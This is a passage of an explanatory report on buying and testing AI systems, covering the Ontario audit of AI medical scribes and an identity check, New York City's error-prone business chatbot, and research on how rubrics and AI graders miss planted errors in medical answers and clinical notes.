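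A vendor's presence in Ontario, including its ownership, local partnerships and headquarters location, was worth eight times as many points as accuracy. A company that scored zero for local presence needed full marks on everything else to reach the pass mark of 371. It could have offered a perfect scribe and still failed for requesting a contract change, which also lost points. A company with full marks for local presence could have scored zero for accuracy, lost another 139 points on other criteria and still passed. Favouring local suppliers is a legitimate aim for a public buyer, but under this scoring, local presence could make up for errors such as recording the wrong drug.

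The 4% slightly understates the attention Supply Ontario gave to accuracy, because evaluators also considered, under clinical format, whether vendors monitored and improved the accuracy of their notes. But a vendor's description of how it monitors errors is weaker evidence about accuracy than two notes that contain errors.

The auditors recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores for them. The minimum scores are much more effective than the extra weight. If accuracy had been worth 40 points instead of 20, with the pass mark still at 70%, the average approved vendor would have passed by 32 points, and would have passed even with a zero for accuracy. The weight would have had to rise much further to matter. If accuracy and presence in Ontario had swapped weights, the average approved vendor would have scored about 370, almost exactly the pass mark.

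The 20 vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, so a minimum of 15 would have rejected at least four of them. The exact number is unclear because the auditors did not publish individual marks. Whether a vendor met the minimum would also have depended on how many points the evaluator took off for a wrong drug. Supply Ontario could have avoided that problem by rejecting any scribe that recorded the wrong drug, which would have left eight vendors on the list.

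Supply Ontario might have approved all 20 scribes even if it had weighed the errors properly, because doctors are supposed to correct the notes and a flawed draft can still save time. If so, the scribes were not faulty in the sense used here, since the buyer would have accepted them knowingly. But Supply Ontario set the weights before anyone had seen the notes, and the auditors describe no later decision that the errors were tolerable. A buyer that wants to accept known errors can record that decision and tell users which errors to look for.

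### The replies

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases but refused to increase the weights. It argued that the mandatory and scored requirements together gave enough weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. This argument is weak for accuracy, because the mandatory requirements relied on vendors' own declarations. Supply Ontario also said the new minimums would emphasise security and privacy but did not mention accuracy, so it is unclear whether a future AI scribe could still pass with a zero for the accuracy of its notes.

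Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had arisen in testing and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* quotes him as saying that the software was still being tested and was "not actually in operational use with doctors".

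The errors appeared in testing, but the vendors still won approval. A test protects patients only if a bad result changes the product or the decision to buy it. The vendors may have fixed the faults before doctors started using their products, but the auditors do not report any retest. By June 2026, about 5,000 Ontario physicians were using an AI scribe, according to a spokesperson for the health minister quoted by Giancola and Vescera in *An approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*.

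The spokesperson also said there were no known reports of patient harm. That is some reassurance, but a detail missing from a record may cause harm months later, when nobody connects it with the scribe.

#### What doctors said

Several physicians thought the audit was too harsh. In Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, points out that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have improved a great deal since. He is probably right about the models, but the approved list runs until April 2028, so a clinic could choose a scribe in 2027 based on a test from 2024. Changes to the models are a reason to repeat the test, because an update that improves a model can also introduce new errors.

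Li also objects that physicians have always had to check their notes, including dictated ones. A doctor who has just seen the patient is well placed to do so. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, noticed and corrected two of his scribe's errors. It had recorded a patient from Iran as coming from Iraq, and another who had two drinks a week as not drinking. He says he has not noticed errors in how the scribe summarises a visit, but there may have been some that he missed.

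Even careful checking leaves many errors when the number of consultations is large. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that a national scribe programme run by Canada Health Infoway, a digital health organisation, has covered about 1.2 million consultations a month. If a scribe got a drug wrong in one note in 50 and doctors caught nine of every ten such errors, about 2,400 records a month would still contain the wrong drug. Both rates are invented, and nobody has measured what share of these errors doctors catch in ordinary practice in Ontario.

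The auditors recommended that AI scribes make users confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario said it would examine whether this was feasible. A confirmation button would record who accepted the note, but a doctor could click it without reading the note.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, argue in *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (Healthy Debate, 2026) that the most important finding was Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' own statements. The evidence supports them on security and privacy. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted no outside security report or certification, and five submitted no assessment of security threats or privacy risks. The accuracy test was better because evaluators at least saw some output and judged it themselves.

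Raza and Spithoff also point out that clinicians had reason to trust the list. Supply Ontario announced in *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025) that the approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy. Its description of the purchase for buyers, *Artificial Intelligent Solutions*, states that vendors had to provide at least one recognised security certification. The auditors found that bidders could instead give a date for supplying their security documents. A clinic that relied on the description would have believed that all 20 vendors had a certificate, but 11 had submitted none.

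### Ontario since the audit

Supply Ontario opened the list to more vendors in January 2026, after the auditors had finished their fieldwork but before they published their report. According to Supply Ontario (2026), only new vendors could apply, so the round did not require the original 20 to take another test. The announcement did not mention any change to the scoring. The list now has 29 vendors.

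In June 2026, Giancola and Vescera reported that all 20 original vendors were still on the list. One had advertised its scribe with praise from two doctors whom the reporters could not find in any Canadian medical register. Neither the company nor Supply Ontario answered their questions. France Gélinas, an opposition politician, called for the province to restart the process and make every vendor reapply.

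The next large test of whether Ontario has changed its methods will be its purchase of a medical record system for primary care across the province. *Ontario Launches Provincial Primary Care Record Procurement* (Santis Health, 2026) reports that the province opened the competition in July. Raza and Spithoff had urged the province to apply the lessons from the scribes before the competition began.

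No independent check of the promised changes has appeared. CP24's *Ontario auditor general releasing annual report on subway routes, animal welfare* (2026), a preview of the Auditor General's December report, does not list the scribes among the report's subjects. Her office normally follows up on its recommendations after two years and after five, so the first follow-up is due in 2028, the year the current list expires.

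The auditors also recommended live demonstrations. These seem practical, since Canada Health Infoway's programme used them, along with vendor testing by a national advisory group, to choose its scribes. More than 10,000 health-care providers registered within two weeks. The evaluation that followed mainly covered users' experience. About 90% of clinicians found the scribe valuable, and about 80% reported a significantly lower mental load. These results are good reasons to use a scribe, but they do not measure how often the notes were wrong.

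### An identity check tested on 214 people

The same auditors examined a system that will let Ontarians prove their identity online before they use government services. Users take a live video of themselves smiling or moving their face, and the software checks whether they are real people and match the identity they claim.

Grading such a test takes no special knowledge, because anyone who knows each participant's identity can see whether the system wrongly rejected them. The vendor supplied two test reports, and both were weak in their choice of participants. The first, from November 2022, covered 214 people and described this group as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canada's population. The second, from February 2023, covered tests of whether the system could detect attempts to fool it, but included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

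A small sample is especially uninformative about minorities. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative sample of 214 people contains about 11 of its members. Even if the system recognised all 11, it could still wrongly reject up to 24% of the group, at 95% confidence. If it recognised all 214 people, the upper limit on the overall rejection rate would be about 1.4%, even though the rate for the group could be much higher.

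Ontario's rules for government AI require testing with representative data. The ministry did not challenge the vendor's reports, even though the vendor disclosed the main limitation of one report in the report itself. At the time of the audit, the ministry had no plan for a better test or for monitoring bias after launch. An official with no technical training could have read the vendor's warning and asked for a larger study, which a specialist in face recognition could have designed.

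The ministry agreed with the auditors' recommendation to validate vendors' test results. It says it has since adopted a phased launch with a more diverse group of test users, and that people will be able to prove their identity in person instead. The auditors have not yet verified this.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City is a real example similar to the imaginary office with the benefits chatbot. In October 2023, it launched a chatbot, powered by Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Five months later, reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY asked it questions and found that it was advising businesses to break the law.

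Wilkins, a correspondent for the technology site Futurism, gives two examples. The chatbot told an employer that it could take part of its workers' tips, which did not follow from the information the chatbot had just given. It also told a shop owner that a store could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*, it also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers. These examples show that the chatbot gave dangerous answers, but not how often it did so.

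Published accounts do not show who, if anyone, graded the chatbot's answers before launch. The city may have had no test, a test without these questions, or a grader who did not know the rules. The cash rule is easy to look up, so a clerk who checked it could have caught that error without a lawyer. The error about tips would have been harder for a clerk to catch, because the accurate first half of the answer might have led the clerk to trust the conclusion in the second half.

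New York City kept its chatbot online after reports of its errors appeared. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that its answers were "wrong in some areas" but defended the decision, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

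At launch, the city promised "trusted information". It later added a warning to the page, telling users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active*, 2024). The warning shifted responsibility for finding errors from the city, as the buyer, to shop owners, who were using the chatbot because they did not know the rules. Ontario's reliance on doctors to correct the scribes' notes is more defensible, since doctors know medicine and were present at the consultations.

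The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to close it as part of an effort to save money. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000.

### IBM Watson at MD Anderson

An older American case shows that an audit can examine an AI project without establishing whether its output was any good. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, spent $62.1 million on a project with IBM's Watson system and then abandoned it. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that an audit found the centre had skirted the university system's procurement rules.

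That finding concerns how MD Anderson bought and paid for the system. It does not cover which doctors judged Watson's output, how many mistakes they found or how many they missed. Whether a hospital follows purchasing rules does not determine whether it buys a good system, so the finding is not proof that medical AI gave bad advice, although people sometimes cite the project as such. Watson is also unlike the language models that hospitals buy today, so even a full set of the doctors' marks would be of limited use to a current buyer.

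### Why audits give no false-pass rate

Auditors usually choose what to examine because they suspect a problem or because a lot of money or sensitive data is involved. The 20 faulty scribes in Ontario are therefore weak evidence of how many scribes elsewhere would fail the same test.

The Ontario auditors worked from the evaluators' comments and did not report having anyone regrade the notes. Regrading could have revealed errors that the evaluators missed. At 15 minutes a note, a second group of clinicians could have compared all 40 notes with the recordings in ten hours of work. This would have given a false-pass rate for expert graders in a real purchase, which no published study appears to provide. Auditors are among the few outsiders with the power to obtain the material needed to calculate it.

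They would also need to see the failed bids. The Ontario figures cover only approved vendors, so they cannot show whether any vendor was rejected for poor notes.

Auditors' training affects which problems they find. Spence is an accountant. Her staff could see that accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530 without knowing medicine, and they needed only basic statistics to see that 214 people were too few. They would have needed a doctor to discover that another doctor had passed a note with the wrong dose.

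## Whether reference answers, rubrics and AI graders can replace an expert

A buyer that cannot have a doctor or lawyer read every answer can record some of their knowledge in advance, as reference answers or a rubric, or rely on an AI grader to supply it. These substitutes are best at catching errors that somebody expected.

### Reference answers

With a reference answer, the grader only has to judge whether two texts agree. The city's clerk can catch an answer that contradicts the stored one and, if she checks point by point, one that leaves something out. As in the legal tests, she cannot check details the chatbot adds, such as an application fee the stored answer does not mention.

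Errors in the reference answers also distort the score, as the re-audits of medical tests showed. Even a professional's work can be a poor reference. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to their study of AI scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. Notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. Clinicians may leave out details on purpose, so many of these notes may have been good enough for their original use. But a hospital that used them as reference answers could penalise a scribe for correctly recording what the clinician left out.

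A language model can help write the reference answer if a source document contains everything the answer should. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in transcripts of 30 invented consultations. Three of its lists failed a quality check. In the other 27 consultations, it found 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had listed. Deciding which facts matter is harder. Two models rating the importance of the same facts barely agreed beyond chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though that comparison used a different pair of models and more facts.

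### Rubrics

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rubric score falls when a medical answer contains an error. Their first experiment used MedHallu (unrelated to the *MedHalu* experiment with laypeople), a collection of questions that each have one right and one wrong answer. Three AI graders scored 490 pairs of answers using three kinds of rubric. The first had 12 generic criteria, such as medical accuracy. Language models wrote the other two for each question, one with about eight fairly general criteria and one with about 29, most of which named specific facts.

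The researchers used the paired AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, plus half the share of ties. A value of 1 means the right answer always scores higher, and 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This measure makes the grader look more useful than it would be to a buyer, who has no corrected copy of each answer to compare scores with.

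| Rubric | Qwen3-14B (smallest grader) | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 (strongest grader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Written for the question, general criteria | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Written for the question, specific facts | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The result depended heavily on what the grader already knew when the rubric was generic, but when the rubric gave specific facts to check, the smallest model did almost as well as the strongest. This is good evidence that a rubric can supply knowledge a grader lacks. Tailoring the rubric to the question was not enough if its criteria remained general.

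The models that wrote the specific criteria had the unusual advantage of seeing most of the research abstract from which the right answer came. On the hardest questions, a simple program that compared each answer with the same text did nearly as well as the rubric. A buyer with a reliable source document may therefore gain more from the document itself than from turning it into 29 criteria.

Farrow and colleagues also removed the fact-checking criteria, which made up 79% of the specific rubrics for the 195 hard pairs. One such criterion was that the answer must attribute type 1 diabetes to an immune attack on insulin-producing cells. With all the criteria, GPT-4.1 scored the right answer higher in 77.4% of the hard pairs and tied 3.6%. Ties count as half, so the paired AUROC was 0.774 + 0.018 = 0.792. Without the fact-checking criteria, it scored the right answer higher in 46.7% and tied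 39.0%, giving 0.467 + 0.195 = 0.662. Many more pairs tied because the remaining criteria concerned matters such as tone, structure and coverage, which a confident wrong answer can satisfy as fully as a right one.

#### One error in an otherwise unchanged answer

The main experiment used three medical benchmarks that come with their own rubrics. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, answered the questions. A second model, which did not see the rubrics, then introduced one error of a chosen type into each answer and left the rest unchanged. Automated checks rejected edits that were too large, clumsy or trivial.

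Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) checked a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They were unanimous about wrong doses, wrong thresholds and advice that understated the urgency of a problem, but divided over invented studies. One edit recommended aspirin instead of paracetamol or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection, and both reviewers recognised the danger. The researchers had highlighted each change, so the review does not show whether clinicians would have noticed the errors unaided.

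| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Answer with the error scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31% | 58% | 11% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16% | 77% | 7% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7% | 89% | 4% | 0.516 |

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, so a lack of medical expertise cannot explain these results. HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, which probably explains many of its ties between the original answer and the one with the error. But adding criteria does not reliably help. Questions with longer rubrics produced fewer ties but no higher paired AUROC, because the additional score differences favoured the answer with the error about as often as the original.

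The next table shows the HealthBench results by type of error. The third column gives the share of altered answers for which the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content, as judged by three AI models. The last column comes from a later test, in which the researchers added a criterion describing each type of error. (The table leaves out failure to ask for more information, because there were only six such pairs.)

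| Planted error | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion | Caught by the added criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency understated | 0.846 | 24% | 44% |
| Wrong treatment | 0.774 | 45% | 62% |
| Missed contraindication | 0.761 | 47% | 57% |
| Urgency overstated | 0.675 | 47% | 86% |
| Important step omitted | 0.615 | 35% | 2% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 0.593 | 41% | 27% |
| Conclusion applied too broadly | 0.552 | 64% | 1% |
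| Wrong dose or schedule | 0.541 | 72% | 31% |
| Unjustified certainty | 0.541 | 79% | 15% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 0.524 | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 0.518 | 88% | 17% |
| Invented evidence | 0.516 | 95% | 91% |

For the last five types, the paired AUROC could be no better than chance. A physician who writes a rubric for a question about chest pain will probably ask whether the answer recommends emergency care, but cannot easily predict which numbers in a long answer will be wrong or which study the model will invent.

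Even relevant criteria often missed the error, with a paired AUROC of 0.61 for individual criteria. For a dosage error, a criterion counted as relevant if it mentioned the drug, so an answer could satisfy it by recommending the right drug at a dangerous dose. The city's specialist would have the same problem with a criterion such as "explains the income limit", so the criterion should give the figure.

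A newer grader helped only a little. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, the paired AUROC was 0.66 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.62 with GLM 5.2 and 0.61 with GPT-4.1. Ties were the most common result with all three graders.

These figures show that a buyer could receive a much more dangerous answer and see the same rubric score. They are not false-pass rates, because the original answers may have contained other errors and the test had no pass mark.

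#### Asking for known errors and looking up claims

The criteria that described types of error produced few false alarms. Under 2% of the original answers met each criterion, except the one about failing to ask for more information, which about 45% met.

But the 91% for invented evidence is misleading. When Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still flagged the evidence as invented in 29. It also flagged eight of ten answers that cited older real studies. The criterion had mostly led the grader to flag citations, whether or not they were real. The false-alarm rate on the original answers may have been low only because few of them cited a study in the same way.

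Graders detected omissions more often when the rubric was specific. A general criterion about missing steps caught 2% of the omissions, while HealthBench's own rubrics scored the original answer higher than the version with the omission in 34% of those pairs. When a physician had written that the answer must mention a particular warning, the grader had something definite to look for.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 look up sources for 380 pairs on which the rubric scores had tied. It split each answer into about 32 claims and searched the web for evidence on each one. The researchers left out omissions, since a missing statement cannot be looked up. The method identified 89% of the planted errors as claims to check and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It also flagged the corresponding original claim in 55% of the pairs.

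If all those original claims were correct, the false-pass rate was 22% and the false-fail rate 55%. A grader with these rates would pass 45% of the answers from a system that was always right and 22% from one that was always wrong, a gap of only 23 points. Nobody checked the original claims independently, so some that the look-up failed may have been wrong. The look-up could help an expert decide what to read, but a buyer could not use its marks to measure accuracy.

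### AI graders

AI graders often seem close to experts at choosing the better of two answers. Hwang and colleagues compared their own tests of AI graders on research reports with published ones. In the tests that gave percentages, AI graders agreed with experts on 50% to 75% of comparisons, and experts agreed with one another on 55% to 84%. But Hwang and colleagues also cite evidence, including 2024 work by Szymanski and colleagues, that a grader can match people's overall preferences and still miss what experts expect from an answer.

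Checking statements against a source is a more promising task for AI graders. In their study of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 result from Chung and colleagues, whose AI checker had access to the patient's record and agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a checker of this kind, which splits a summary into statements and compares them with facts retrieved from the record.

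The 93.2% comes from the best of several configurations. Like the city clerk's agreement with the specialist, it does not show how many of the wrong statements the checker missed. It also covers only the statements in the summary, so a summary that left out a drug allergy could get full marks.

#### Omissions in clinical notes

In a companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested whether AI graders notice such gaps. They made pairs of clinical notes, one complete and the other with a single fault. The fault was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or changed fact in 202. They tried eight versions of an AI grader, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the grader gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

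The graders ranked the complete note above the faulty one with a paired AUROC of 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or changed content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers suggest that omissions are harder to detect because they leave no text to check. Changing the wording, combining repeated marks and using software to search for a better prompt did not produce a grader that could reliably flag omissions in single notes.

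The grader did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. In effect, it wrote a rubric specific to each consultation. The researchers tried this both as a single request to the model and as a series of separate steps.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, asked eight times | 42% | 32% | $0.035 |
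| Detailed hand-written prompt with examples | 8% | 3% | $0.005 |
| Facts listed and checked in one request | 37% | 6% | $0.046 |
| Facts listed and checked in separate steps | 25% | 3% | $0.45 |

Even the better of the two fact-listing methods failed to flag 63% of the notes with an omission and 41% of the notes that left out a critical fact. It flagged only 4 of the 57 notes in which a fact was missing from its main place but still mentioned elsewhere. As in the scribe study, whether such a case counts as an omission is a matter of judgement.

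The more expensive method has the advantage of identifying the missing fact, so a clinician can check it without rereading the whole note. Its judgements of importance still needed review. A physician on the research team regraded ten facts that the method had rated critical. The physician agreed with only one of those ratings in a blind review and with six after seeing more context, but considered all ten facts clinically relevant. The method was also poor at detecting added or changed content (0.66), so a hospital would need a second grader for that.

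The error rates did not carry over to real scribe notes. With its threshold unchanged, the single-request method flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of the notes in which the earlier study had confirmed no error. After the researchers reset the threshold, the method flagged 32% and 5%, respectively. A hospital would therefore need some checked notes before it could set up the grader.

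The gap may narrow with better models or more computing. Most of the graders in the study had to answer without working through the problem first. When the researchers let one do so, its paired AUROC on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Without a special procedure, a Gemini model flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of complete ones, but it was still much better at detecting added or changed content.

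The researchers' commercial interest in evaluation tools is less of a concern here, because the grader their own company uses scored only 0.52 on omissions. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, and a similar share of factual errors. A doctor who replaced the AI grader and read without a checklist might therefore also miss most omissions.

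### How to use a few hours of an expert's time

Suppose the city's specialist has 20 hours and can grade an answer in six minutes. The chatbot has answered 1,000 different questions, 200 of them wrongly. (All these figures are invented.)

If the specialist grades a random sample of 200 answers, she will find about 40 errors. Assuming her marks are right, she can estimate the chatbot's accuracy to within about 5.5 percentage points.

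An AI grader could instead choose which answers the specialist reads. If it performed like the single-request method, it would cost about $46 and flag 74 wrong answers along with 50 right ones. She could check those in about 12 hours, but 126 errors would remain among the answers she had not seen. If the office counted the unflagged answers as right, it would report an accuracy of 92.6%, when the true figure is 80%.

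She should therefore spend the remaining hours on a random sample of 76 unflagged answers, which would contain about 11 errors. She would then have found about 85 errors, twice as many as with random sampling alone, but her accuracy estimate would have a wider margin of error, about 7 points. The shortlist is more useful for finding faults to show the vendor, while random sampling alone is better for deciding whether the chatbot meets a threshold.

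Writing a rubric for a question would take longer than grading an answer. At 15 minutes each, the specialist could cover 80 questions in her 20 hours, and somebody else would still have to grade the answers. The office could reuse the rubrics for rival products and for every update, whereas grading 200 answers from each of three vendors would take the specialist 60 hours. She could improve the rubrics by reading some real answers first, which would show her errors she had not expected. She would still need to grade a small random sample after each test to find out what the rubrics had missed.

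Some of these arrangements have more evidence behind them than others, but none of the evidence comes from a buyer's acceptance test. Using AI to direct experts to suspicious cases worked in the re-audits of medical chatbot answers and calculation questions, which were research projects. The statistics of random sampling apply equally to buyers.

Farrow and colleagues tested only AI graders, so their findings are less direct evidence for giving an expert's rubric to a clerk. A clerk might notice something odd that no criterion mentions, or might check only the listed criteria.
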